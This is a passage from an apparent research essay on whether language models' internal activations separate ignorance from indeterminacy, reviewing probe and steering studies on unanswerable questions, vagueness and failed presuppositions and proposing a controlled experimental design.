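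Kamiński and colleagues decided in advance to call the signals separate if the average AUROC on other datasets was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 lower than on the probe's own dataset. Four of the six models met this rule, and all six did when each probe's layer was chosen using only its training data. But the rule averages over mathematics, passages and known-unknowns, so we can't use it to tell which of them has a separate signal.

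### Known-unknowns and their wording

Known-unknowns datasets are the obvious candidate for testing this, but they have a serious flaw. Their answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, so a probe can do well by recognising the type of writing. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, asked crowd workers to write KUQ's 3,437 unanswerable questions, then took the answerable questions closest in meaning from three existing collections of factual questions. SelfAware also combines factual questions from existing collections with unanswerable questions from elsewhere.

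Kamiński and colleagues measured this with a classifier that had no access to the models. It used TF-IDF, which scores a word higher the more often it appears in a question and lower the more questions it appears in. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, and 0.89–0.91 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. KUQ therefore has the same problem as SelfAware and can't serve as a check on it.

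On the mathematics and passage datasets, the same method did 44 to 72 percentage points worse than the probes. Its AUROC on SUM was 0.24, probably because each unanswerable problem there is a slightly edited copy of an answerable one. A classifier that has learned the label of one version will tend to wrongly give the other version the same label.

In a probe trained on SelfAware, as in the (1, 5) probe above, a much larger difference in style may thus hide a shared signal. To test this, Kamiński and colleagues used lexical residualization, which meant predicting each activation from the question's TF-IDF scores, subtracting the prediction, and training new probes on what was left. The new probes still detected SelfAware's unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81–0.92, so the original probes had not relied on word choice alone. But the new probes transferred to mathematics better than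 the original ones in every model.

| Model | SelfAware to SUM, original | SelfAware to SUM, residualized | Between SelfAware and KUQ, residualized | SelfAware to both mathematics sets, residualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
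| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

If known-unknowns had their own signal, a SelfAware probe should transfer better to KUQ than to mathematics. After residualization, this is clearly true only for Granite. The difference is 0.02 in the two Qwen models and Ministral, and in both Gemma models the probe transfers better to mathematics. Residualization is an imperfect control because it misses aspects of style that single words don't capture. It may also remove genuine information, since a word such as "will" helps show that a question is about the future.

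Whitening also weakened the case for a separate signal. Kamiński and colleagues computed a difference-of-averages direction for each dataset and compared the angles between these directions. In all six models, the known-unknowns direction was 5 to 16 degrees further from the plane of the mathematics and passage directions than those two were from each other. But angles depend on how the entries are scaled. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45 degrees apart. If the second entry normally varies ten times as much as the first, dividing it by ten gives (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), which are about 6 degrees apart. Whitening corrects for such differences in all entries and removes the correlations between them. After whitening, the extra angle was between −2.4 and +1.4 degrees and was not reliably above zero in any model.

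The choice of layer also changed the result. Kamiński and colleagues first chose the layer where probes did best on average over four datasets, then chose again using all six datasets, which changed the layer in three models. KUQ probes scored above 0.65 on SUM in three of the six models at the first set of layers, but in only one at the second.

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that it is unresolved whether models represent known-unknowns separately. That seems right, because each piece of evidence for a separate signal disappears in some models under a reasonable change of method. They did not run steering experiments, so we don't know whether any of these directions affects what the models write.

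Probes seem to transfer better to known-unknowns than from them. A probe trained on the combined mathematics and passage data had an AUROC on SelfAware of 0.86 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.68 for Ministral-3-8B. These figures are optimistic because Kamiński and colleagues chose the best layer using the test data, but they agree with Lavi and colleagues' SelfAware scores. The asymmetry could arise because a probe trained on cleaner data picks up a shared signal that stylistic differences obscure in SelfAware. It could also arise because SelfAware's two classes differ so much in style that many unrelated directions would partly separate them.

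### The same missing information in a conversation

Another experiment by Kamiński and colleagues shows that we can conclude little from a failed transfer. They built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. In one, the user says that they made six trays of muffins, then that each tray holds twelve, then that muffins sell for $2 each, and finally that they are donating a quarter of the muffins. The question of how much money they will raise has no determinate answer until the user gives the last piece.

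This is the same kind of underspecification as in the mathematics datasets. Yet in three of the four models tested, probes trained on single questions had AUROCs of only 0.20–0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had previously worked best. They usually classified the information as complete one or two turns too early. If a change of format can make a probe fail, its failure on known-unknowns doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents them differently.

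New probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a TF-IDF classifier using only the user's words reached 0.91. The two were about equal when Kamiński and colleagues compared conversations at the same turn. The activations contain the information, but the probes may have got it from surface features of the text.

Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly between kinds of question. Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on other kinds of question to decide when a model should abstain. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B and Granite-4.1-8B abstained on 94–99% of mathematics questions and on no SQuAD questions, although the probes mostly ranked questions within each dataset better than chance. Across four models, the method raised the share of correct behaviour by 15–21 percentage points over the unaided model, but simply telling the model to abstain when necessary beat the method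 by 5–9 points. A signal can therefore be shared, as measured by AUROC, and still be of little use with a fixed threshold.

### Questions that break a formal rule

Some questions have no answer because they break a rule of mathematics or programming. Du and Hu (2026) call this structural impossibility in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*. Their examples are the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined, and the result of a Python expression that produces an error because it treats a number as text. Structural impossibility resembles presupposition failure, since "the value of cot(−540°)" refers to nothing, like "the present king of France". Neither more facts nor a clarification would supply an answer.

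These questions avoid many of the problems with SelfAware and KUQ. Anyone can check the labels by applying the rules. Du and Hu used a language model to write 800 pairs of mathematics questions and 800 pairs of programming questions. Both questions in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has an answer. Question length alone predicted the labels no better than guessing.

To find a direction for impossibility, they removed the 100 directions along which the activations for answerable questions vary most, then took the difference of averages in what remained. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the mean AUROC was 0.939 (range 0.841 to 0.993), compared with 0.907 without the removal step. Six models without instruction training averaged 0.98 on the mathematics questions, so the signal doesn't depend on that training.

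Such a direction might only detect suspicious details within one dataset, such as a zero after a division sign, so testing it on other datasets is more informative. Du and Hu report that AUROC fell by an average of 0.08, to roughly 0.86, when they applied a direction outside the dataset it came from. An AUROC that high looks more like a largely shared signal for impossible mathematics and impossible code, although Du and Hu take the drop as evidence against a single generic signal for unanswerability.

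The models often answered these questions anyway, returning 0 for cot(−540°), for example. To find out why, Du and Hu compared the impossibility direction with the safety-refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had found in 2024 that the safety-refusal direction controls whether models refuse harmful requests. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.087, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, so the impossibility signal is almost entirely separate from the refusal signal.

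This angle also depends on the coordinates. In the full activations, without the removal step, the average cosine was 0.240 and the highest was 0.781. Du and Hu attribute about four-fifths of the cosine in the full activations to features that answerable prompts share, such as topic and format. That is plausible, but the whitening results are a reason not to rely much on any single angle.

Du and Hu also made a more informative comparison, using the models' behaviour on impossible questions. They derived another direction from the difference between impossible questions that a model recognised as invalid in its reply and those it answered. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.40 across the six main cases, so the signal for impossibility overlaps only partly with whatever determines whether the model mentions the problem.

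Steering with the impossibility direction changed the models' replies. Du and Hu added the direction while models answered valid questions and counted how often the models then called the question invalid. They also subtracted it on impossible questions that the models had recognised as invalid, and counted how often the models then gave an answer. In Mistral-7B, adding the direction changed replies more often than adding a random direction did, by 33 percentage points on mathematics and 35 on code. For subtraction, the differences were 38 and 44 points. On code, the differences for adding and subtracting were 35–52 points in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B, and 22–24 in Qwen3-8B.

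The results on mathematics were less consistent. Subtracting the direction had effects of 48 points in Gemma-3-4B and 42 points in Qwen3-8B, but adding it had much less effect. Neither worked well in Qwen3-14B. Strong steering often turned the replies into gibberish, which Du and Hu counted as failures. They also report the best of four steering strengths in each case, which tends to make the effects look somewhat larger.

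Du and Hu then tried two other kinds of question. On SQuAD questions whose answer was missing from the passage, adding the direction increased the number of replies that reported missing evidence by only 4 to 24 points more than adding a random direction did. They couldn't measure the opposite effect because only seven replies across the four models had reported missing evidence to begin with, which reflects the models' habits more than their activations. On false-premise questions such as "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?", they tested only detection. A direction derived from impossible mathematics detected these questions with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.90 across eight models. Impossible mathematics and false premises thus seem to share much of their signal in some models and very little in others.

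### What the labels mix together

Even perfectly separating known-unknowns from other unanswerable questions wouldn't separate ignorance from indeterminacy, because the known-unknowns datasets contain examples of both. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) puts KUQ and SelfAware in a single class of knowledge that is unknown to any model. Kamiński and colleagues excluded KUQ's ambiguous and false-premise questions, but four categories remain.

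| Category | Number in KUQ | Example | Does it have a determinate answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 659 | What will be the top-performing stock in 10 years? | Yes, unless the future is still open |
| Unsolved | 437 | Is there a physics theory that can explain everything? | Presumably |
| Controversial | 676 | How do you describe happiness? | No single right answer |
| Counterfactual | 568 | What would happen if the US had lost the Independence War? | Disputed |

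Only 19% of the questions in these categories are about unsolved problems, the clearest cases of ignorance. Philosophers disagree about whether every counterfactual has a truth value. Robert Stalnaker, for instance, applied van Fraassen's method to counterfactuals, which leaves some without one. The categories also overlap. "Which city would hold the next Olympics if Detroit hadn't been elected?" is listed under false assumptions, but it is also a counterfactual question about a future event.

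KUQ's category labels make it possible to compare unsolved questions with controversial ones. Crowd workers wrote both, so a probe couldn't rely on the difference between crowd-written questions and those from factual collections. The wording would still differ, since "How do you describe" is more typical of one category than the other, so the comparison would need a TF-IDF baseline and residualization. But it would come much closer to testing ignorance against indeterminacy than any comparison with factual questions.

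The passage datasets have a different problem, which is that their labels describe the passage and not the model's knowledge. For example, a Natural Questions item about when the NBA added the three-point line is labelled "unanswerable" because the accompanying passage is about indoor soccer, but a model may remember the well-known answer, 1979. Some labels are also wrong. Lavi and colleagues examined 25 Natural Questions items labelled "unanswerable" that their method had misclassified, and found 11 labelling errors.

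Labels for unsolved problems can also become outdated. The physics question in KUQ is still open, but several famous problems have been solved in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Williams, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November, on the same day that Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Any dataset that lists these problems as unsolved now mislabels them. Labels for questions about the future also become outdated once the date in question has passed.

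*UQ* (2025), a collection of 500 unsolved questions, handles this better than a fixed dataset. It acknowledges that some of the questions may be unsolved only because they have received little attention, and tries to identify these by inspecting proposed answers and favouring questions that many people have engaged with. According to UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, it also keeps testing models on the questions over time and has a community check proposed solutions.

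An expired label could be useful to a probe researcher. Suppose the Riemann hypothesis is proved, and two versions of a model differ mainly in that one learned from text written before the proof and the other from text that includes it. If the newer version's "unanswerable" score for the Riemann hypothesis is much lower, the probe is sensitive to what people currently know. If the score for "How do you describe happiness?" stays the same, the drop is not just a general shift in scores between the two versions.

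## Do models register failed presuppositions and borderline cases?

Researchers can't look up the correct label for "A man of 178 cm is tall" the way they can look up whether anyone has solved a mathematical problem. They have to take the label from a theory or from people's judgments, which don't fit any one theory well.

### How people judge borderline cases

In *On the psychology of vague predicates*, Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999) asked 652 students in Italy to place boundaries for words such as "tall", "old" and "expensive". Some students gave the smallest height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, and others gave the greatest height at which it is false. In one trial the averages were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm, a gap of 11 cm.

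The gap counts against subvaluationism, on which a borderline man is both tall and not tall, so the two ranges should overlap. It fits supervaluationism, on which a borderline man is neither. But Bonini and colleagues preferred an epistemic explanation, in which people treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary they can't locate, and would rather withhold a word than misapply it. Each group therefore names a height at which it feels safe. The same caution would produce a gap for a precise word if people didn't know its cut-off, so the gap alone isn't enough to choose between the two explanations.

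Bonini and colleagues also argued against gaps. If "true" means supertrue, then "It is true that he is tall" should be harder to satisfy than "He is tall", and questions that mention truth and falsity should produce a wider gap. They reported no such difference. In *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), Alxatib and Pelletier objected that the figures do differ on the negative side. The greatest height averaged 165.7 cm for "It is false that he is tall" and 161.9 cm for "He is not tall". They think this difference is probably significant, but it doesn't support a theory that equates truth with supertruth. That theory predicts a wider gap when the questions use the words "true" and "false", but the gap was about 13 cm with those words and 18 cm without them.

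Alxatib and Pelletier then ran their own experiment. They showed 76 students in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches tall, and asked about four statements for each man. These were the answers for the man of 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm):

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
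| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Among the students, 46% called "He is tall" true, 67% called "He is not tall" false, and 21% called both statements false. If "tall" had a sharp boundary, the first two figures should be equal. Alxatib and Pelletier take these results as support for truth-value gaps, assuming that students used "false" as the nearest available option to "not true".

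An epistemicist can again reply that people were being cautious. Alxatib and Pelletier answer that cautious people could have chosen "can't tell", but few did, though one of their referees suggested that "can't tell" sounds like giving up. Responses to the contradiction "He is tall and not tall" are better evidence against the epistemicist. Someone who believes in a hidden cut-off should call that sentence false, however cautious they are, but more students called it true than false.

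That result is also hard to explain on supervaluationism and standard subvaluationism, both of which make the contradiction false. About a third of the students who accepted the contradiction had rejected both of its halves. Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by proposing that "tall" has a strong reading (tall on every reasonable cut-off) and a weak one (tall on at least one), and that hearers choose the strongest reading that makes sense. On the strong reading, a man of 178 cm is neither tall nor not tall, so hearers reject both simple statements. But nobody could be "tall and not tall" on the strong reading, so hearers switch to the weak one, which makes the sentence true of him because he is tall on some cut-offs and not on others.

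The proposal fits the data, but epistemicists could use it too. If hearers look for a sensible meaning, someone who believes in a hidden cut-off might take "tall and not tall" to mean "close to the cut-off".

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, showed 149 students in North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square. The circle was far from the square in the first pair and touched it in the last. Each student rated their agreement with one sentence, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square", for all seven pairs on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Average agreement was just above 2 for the first and last pairs and peaked at 4.1 for the third.

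Few students' highest ratings were near the middle of the scale. More than half gave some pair a 6 or a 7, but they disagreed about which pair. If one student gives 7 to the third pair and 1 to the fourth, and another does the reverse, both pairs average 4 although nobody chose 4. The averages are therefore weaker evidence than they appear for fuzzy logic with the minimum rule, on which a contradiction is at most half true.

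If "near" changed its meaning halfway through the sentence, the students didn't accept a contradiction. Ripley tested for such a change by including sentences that use the word once, as in the example above, and sentences that use it twice. Students agreed with both kinds equally. A contextualist can still say that the meaning stayed the same but students applied different standards to the two halves. Ripley thinks this explanation and dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, fit the results best.

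Ripley defends dialetheism elsewhere, and acknowledges that a dialetheist has to explain why agreement wasn't higher. Epistemicists and supervaluationists can say the students made a mistake, but then they have to explain why about half the students made it mainly for the middle pairs. Fourteen students gave every pair a 1, which is consistent with classical logic.

These findings make human judgments risky to use as probe labels. An average rating of 4 may combine confident judgments that conflict. If people use "tall and not tall" to describe men of middling height, a model trained on human text may learn to treat the phrase as a good description of them. A high truth score for the phrase would then not show that the model accepts contradictions.

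Graded ratings don't settle which theory of vagueness is right either. In *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to 16,800 ratings of sentences such as "Tom had his birthday recently", given how long ago the birthday was. Following Williamson, they interpret the fitted curves as uncertainty about a sharp boundary. But a degree theorist could read the same curves as degrees of truth, and the model would fit equally well.

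### Why some failed presuppositions sound false

Judgments about false presuppositions vary too. Strawson noticed that "The king of France is bald" seems impossible to evaluate, but "The king of France is behind that door" seems false. Stephen Yablo discusses this contrast in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*. One explanation is that a truth-value gap appears only when the sentence is about the king. In a class handout, Holton (2005) gives the counterexample "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which seems to be about the king but still sounds false.

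Kai von Fintel offered another explanation in *Would You Believe It? The King of France Is Back!* (2004). As Holton summarises it, we judge such a sentence false if we would still judge it false after coming to believe the presupposition. Someone who can see that the chair is empty would reject the claim about the chair even if they came to believe that France had a king. But they still wouldn't know whether he was bald.

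Russell's analysis makes both sentences false, which fits how people judge the sentence about the chair, but it needs a further explanation of why the one about baldness sounds different. Strawson's supporters can accept von Fintel's rule because it describes when people reject a sentence, and people may reject a sentence that isn't false. Thalmann (2022) argues that explanations based on what a sentence is about and those based on independent grounds for rejecting it both face empirical problems, and that a good account will have to combine them.

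A low truth score from a probe therefore has two possible sources. If a model has just read that the chair is empty, a low score for "The king of France is sitting in that chair" may reflect the empty chair rather than the missing king. Sentences like the one about baldness are better tests because nothing else in the model's information counts against the claim.

### Not knowing that a premise is false, and answering anyway

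Some early test sets contain false premises that a model may well not recognise. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains about 8,400 labelled questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which have false presuppositions. For example, one person asked how power plants store current, but power plants don't store it. The annotators relied on the most upvoted reply to spot false presuppositions, and sometimes disagreed about whether the questioner had assumed anything false.

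*Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo et al., 2023) instead used 2,365 human-written questions whose premises conflict with common knowledge, such as "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" GPT-3 replied that tiger eggs are larger, but when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, it said they don't. Three other models of similar size also accepted the premise in the first question and denied it in the second. MACAW, a smaller model with 11 billion parameters, accepted it both times. So all five models failed to reject the original question, although four could state the relevant fact and one apparently couldn't.

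A direct question isn't a perfect test of knowledge, however. After further training on false-premise questions, MACAW correctly denied that tigers lay eggs. The training may have brought out knowledge already in the model, or just made it more likely to deny any premise. Hu and colleagues guarded against indiscriminate denial by pairing each false-premise question with a minimally edited version whose premise is true. A model that rejected every premise would classify only half correctly, while models with more than a billion parameters exceeded 70% after training on 256 false-premise questions.

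Some labels are debatable. The set includes a question about why carbon dioxide is composed of oxygen, and a version of that question appears among Du and Hu's false-premise questions. Carbon dioxide contains oxygen, so the premise is false only if "composed of" means "composed entirely of".

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) tested more systematically which false presuppositions models accept. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each of which assumes that a politician did something at another party's conference. One question is whether the audience failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke at the Christian Democrats' conference. They varied the wording that carries the presupposition, the form of the question, the parties, and how likely the event is. They asked each question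 three times and classified the replies by hand.

GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84% of its replies, Llama-3-8B in 16% and Mistral-7B in 2%. Mistral accepted it in 92% and Llama in 50%, and most of Llama's other replies were unclear. All three models are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026. Every question is about politics, so despite the paper's title, the study doesn't show whether models do worse when the stakes are high.

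Sieker and colleagues did not check what information the models had about these events, but their results suggest that ignorance was part of the problem. GPT-4o rejected 94% of unlikely events, such as a politician performing a magic show, but only 74% of likely ones, such as giving a speech. It also did worse when the two parties were politically close. A model that had learned that none of these events happened should have rejected them all about equally, rather than accepting the plausible ones more often. GPT-4o may have had to guess from plausibility, since people rarely write down that a politician did *not* speak at a rival's conference.

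Plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because Llama rejected only 20% of even the unlikely events. It may have lacked the facts, or it may have tended to answer any question it was asked.

A truth probe could help separate these explanations. Researchers could run the premise through the model as a separate statement ("Lars Klingbeil gave a speech at the Christian Democrats' conference") and record the probe's score. If the score is low but the model still answers the question as if the premise were true, the model probably has the information and fails to use it. If the score is middling or high, the model probably lacks the information that the premise is false.

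Researchers could then test only premises that the model treats as false when they stand alone, and check whether its activations also signal a false premise when it processes the question. This check would make it easier to interpret the results for Du and Hu's direction for impossible mathematics, which detected false-premise questions well in some models and poorly in others. If the direction misses a premise that the model doesn't treat as false even on its own, we learn little about how the model represents failed presuppositions.

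### Plural sentences with a truth-value gap

An even simpler way to rule out ignorance is to give the model all the facts. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, October 2026) did this with sentences about groups. Suppose five patients took a drug, and three improved but two didn't. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" seems true. Linguists call this effect homogeneity, and many hold that both sentences are neither true nor false. Adding "all" removes the effect, since "All the patients improved" is false.

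Nakshbandi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios with ten test items each. They asked seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to label each sentence "True", "False" or "Neither". The next table shows how often, on average, the models gave the expected label when only some members of a group had the property.

| Sentence | Expected label | Models that gave it, on average |
|---|---|---|
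| The patients improved | neither | 40% |
| The patients didn't improve | neither | 8% |
| All the patients improved | false | over 99% |
| Not all the patients improved | true | over 99% |

The models called both of the first two sentences "Neither" in only 5% of scenarios on average, and the best model, Gemma-2-9B, did so in 15%. They called the negated sentence false in 84% of cases.

Ignorance can't explain these answers. The text states how many members of the group have the property, and the models' nearly perfect answers about "all" and "not all" show that they understood it. The researchers did not offer "Unknown" as a label because the text leaves nothing to find out.

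Nakshbandi and colleagues conclude that the models have a "bivalence bias", a tendency to force every sentence into true or false. But the pattern has another possible explanation. If a model treated the second sentence as the plain denial of the first, it should call one of them true. In 38% of scenarios, the models called both false. Calling both false would be correct if "The patients improved" meant that all did and "The patients didn't improve" meant that none did, because neither claim negates the other.

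The models' explanations suggest the same thing. When the models reasoned step by step and called the positive sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it as a claim about all the members. For the negated sentence, 48% restated it as a claim about none of them. The prompt mentioned "all, some, or none", which may have encouraged these restatements. A better test of bivalence would use "It is not the case that the patients improved", which is harder to read as a claim that nobody improved.

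Prompting did not reliably produce the expected answers. When Nakshbandi and colleagues stated the rule about plural sentences in the prompt, Yi-1.5-9B called both sentences "Neither" in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%, but Llama-3.1-8B called both false in 99%, up from 54%. On average, the share of scenarios with two "Neither" labels rose to 11% with the rule and to 14% when the models first listed the members, but fell to 1% when they reasoned step by step.

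Some of the expected labels are open to question. People often accept a plural sentence despite a few exceptions, and in about a third of the scenarios all members but one have the property. The models called the positive sentence true in 25% of those scenarios, compared with 9% when the group was about evenly split. Some of these answers may reflect the same tolerance of exceptions. The researchers compare the models with published results on adults and children, not with people who labelled the same items.

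Linguists also disagree about what kind of gap this is. Wehbe, in *Revisiting presuppositional accounts of homogeneity*, argues that it is a failed presupposition that the group is uniform. Others supervaluate over two readings of "the patients": "some of the patients" and "all of the patients". In the example, "The patients improved" is true on the first reading and false on the second, and its negation is the reverse. If a probe found a signal for these sentences, the signal could therefore belong with failed presuppositions, like the king of France, or with borderline cases, like the man of 178 cm.

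Nakshbandi and colleagues tested the models' answers but not their activations. A model could have a distinct internal state for mixed groups and still write "False", much as models in Du and Hu's experiments detected impossible questions and answered them anyway. Nakshbandi and colleagues' items would suit a probe well, because the same facts lead to "neither" for one sentence and "false" for the version with "all".

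### Judging vague words

In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) compared human judgments of vague words with the outputs of models that take both images and text. They collected 20,300 human ratings of how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described 1,089 photographs, each containing 2 to 100 objects. Ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, and ratings for "few" and "a few" fell.

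Wong and colleagues then measured the probability that five models assigned to each statement as an answer to a question about the amount. For LLaVA-OneVision, the correlation with human ratings was 0.52 for "many" and 0.30 for "few". InstructBLIP showed almost no correlation for any of the words. When Wong and colleagues asked for a description of the image instead of the amount, the similarity to human ratings disappeared. They also asked models to rate the statements' accuracy directly, and found that how closely a model matched people depended heavily on the method.

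The probability a model assigns to a statement is a poor measure of whether the model treats it as true, because a true statement can be an unlikely thing to say. People gave high accuracy ratings to statements with no quantity word, such as "There are apples in the image", but the two LLaVA models assigned these statements the lowest probability, presumably because such statements don't answer a question about the amount.

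Wong and colleagues also cite a text-only experiment from 2024 that is closer to the case of the man whose height we know. It gave language models exact numbers, such as 234 yellow balls out of 500, and asked whether many of the balls were yellow. The models' answers matched human judgments less closely for vague words such as "many" than for precise ones. As in the experiment with the patients, missing facts can't explain the difference. But people disagree more about vague words, so even a model that used them as well as any individual speaker might match the average human judgment less closely.

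The photographs form something like a sorites series, in which the number of objects grows in small steps until "few" no longer applies and "many" does. As Ripley's results illustrate, the average across people can change smoothly even if each person switches abruptly at a different number. An average across models or images could also hide abrupt switches. To see whether a single model changes its verdict gradually, researchers would have to record its answers and probe scores at each step of one series, such as heights from 170 to 190 cm in one-centimetre steps.

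## What experiment would separate ignorance from indeterminacy?

Existing experiments tend to change several things at once. For example, invented names are unfamiliar and also refer to nothing, and the unanswerable questions in SelfAware come from different writers than the answerable ones. A better experiment would keep the wording nearly the same while separately varying whether the model has the relevant facts and whether the question has a determinate answer. The predictions of the design proposed below are untested.

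### Four combinations

Each item about height gives two records and then a claim: "One record gives Martin's height as 165 cm and another as 190 cm. The second record is correct. Martin is tall." The claim is then true. If the middle sentence is instead "Only one of the records is correct", Martin is still either clearly tall or clearly not tall, but the model has too little information to determine which, so the item involves ignorance without indeterminacy.

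If the two figures are changed to 177 and 179 cm, both heights are borderline, so Martin is a borderline case whichever record is correct. The question then involves only indeterminacy if the text says which record is correct, and both indeterminacy and ignorance of his height if it doesn't.

Test cases that combine ignorance and indeterminacy are easy to get wrong. Researchers might pick two obscure men, one 178 cm tall and the other 200 cm, whose heights the model never learned. But the model couldn't tell that only one of them is a borderline case, so no probe could separate them. Two close figures for a man's height avoid this, because they show that he is a borderline case without giving his exact height.

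The same structure works for an ambiguous word and for a false presupposition. For the ambiguous word, suppose a museum owns one fruit bat and one cricket bat. For the false presupposition, suppose Anna's only male relative is Paul, who is either her brother or her cousin.

| What the text creates | "Martin is tall" | "The museum's bat weighs over a kilogram" | "Anna's brother is a dentist" |
|---|---|---|---|
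| Neither problem | He measures 190 cm | "Bat" means the cricket bat, which weighs 1,200 g | Her brother Paul is a dentist |
| Ignorance only | He measures 165 or 190 cm | "Bat" means the cricket bat, which weighs 700 or 1,200 g | Her brother Paul is a dentist or an electrician |
| Indeterminacy only | He measures 179 cm | The fruit bat weighs 700 g and the cricket bat 1,200 g, but "bat" could mean either | She has no brother, and her cousin Paul is a dentist |
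| Both | He measures 177 or 179 cm | One bat weighs 700 g and the other 1,200 g, but "bat" could mean either | She has no brother, and her cousin Paul is a dentist or an electrician |

Some of these labels are disputable, but they only need to describe how the items differ. An epistemicist would say that Martin's case has a determinate answer at 179 cm too, and on Russell's analysis the claim about Anna's brother is false if she has no brother.

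### Checking what the model knows

A model may fail to use facts that the text supplies, so researchers should first test it on precise claims based on the same text, such as "Martin is taller than 178 cm". If the text says that Martin's recorded height of 179 cm is correct and the model still gets this claim wrong, the item doesn't belong under "indeterminacy only".

Facts from a text may affect the activations differently than facts from training, so a second version should use questions like the one about the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The labels then have to be specific to each model, and a wrong answer isn't enough to show that a model lacks a fact.

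*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If the correct answer, "Sterling Holloway", scores higher than three of four wrong names, the model's knowledge of that fact is 0.75. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations.

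In tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, the probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the best output-based score. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who relied on the model's answers would have labelled those questions "unknown".

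But a high share doesn't guarantee knowledge. If a model firmly believes one of a hundred wrong answers, the correct answer can still win 99% of its comparisons. These items should be left out, because being misinformed is different from having no answer. For *The Jungle Book*, a model should count as knowing both casts only if it ranks Holloway above Scarlett Johansson for the 1967 film and below her for the 2016 film.

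Gekhman and colleagues' definition covers all wordings of a question, but they used only one per question to save computation. This experiment needs more than one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that 13 models often switched between right and wrong answers when a question was paraphrased, with mismatch rates that reached 23% or more. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025), just adding a space to the prompt changed which questions one method identified as unknown to Llama-3.1-70B, and the old and new sets overlapped by only 65%.

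A fact should therefore count as known only if the correct answer ranks first under every wording, and as unknown only if no answer consistently ranks first. Researchers can leave out facts that meet neither condition. They should also use one probe to label the items and a different one, trained on other facts, to run the experiment. Otherwise the results could just repeat the labels.

Researchers could also create the ignorance themselves. Hager and colleagues made models less certain about easy science questions by partly untraining them on those questions. In principle, this could turn a known fact into an unknown one without changing the question. When they applied probes trained on the altered models to the original ones, the probes' probability estimates improved in 10 of 12 comparisons, but mostly through better calibration rather than ranking. Induced ignorance may therefore only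 partly resemble natural ignorance. Researchers would also need a comparison model untrained on something unrelated, because untraining can change activations in other ways.

### The resolution test

The next step is to add a sentence that might settle the claim and see whether the truth probe moves to a verdict. Ahdritz and colleagues tried a simpler version when they showed a model a possible completion and checked whether it copied it. Here the added sentence can be one of four kinds:

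- the missing fact ("The second record is correct")
- a stipulated cut-off ("In this text, a man is tall if he measures at least 178 cm")
- the intended sense ("Here 'bat' means the cricket bat")
- a corrected premise ("The speaker means Anna's cousin")

A model that understands the text should respond as follows.

| Starting point | After the fact alone | After the cut-off, sense or corrected premise alone | After both |
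|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance only | verdict | no verdict | verdict |
| Indeterminacy only | no verdict | verdict | verdict |
| Both | no verdict | no verdict | verdict |

In the "indeterminacy only" row, the text already contains the fact, so the added sentence only confirms it ("A second measurement also gave 179 cm"). The last row is the most demanding test. If Martin is either 177 or 179 cm tall, a cut-off of 178 cm doesn't settle whether he is tall until we learn which figure is correct, but a cut-off of 175 cm does, because he is tall at either height. A probe that became more confident after any stipulation would not show this difference.

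A probe may score the claim about Anna's brother low from the start, as Russell's analysis would suggest. Researchers should therefore use items that become true after the correction, so that the score has to rise.

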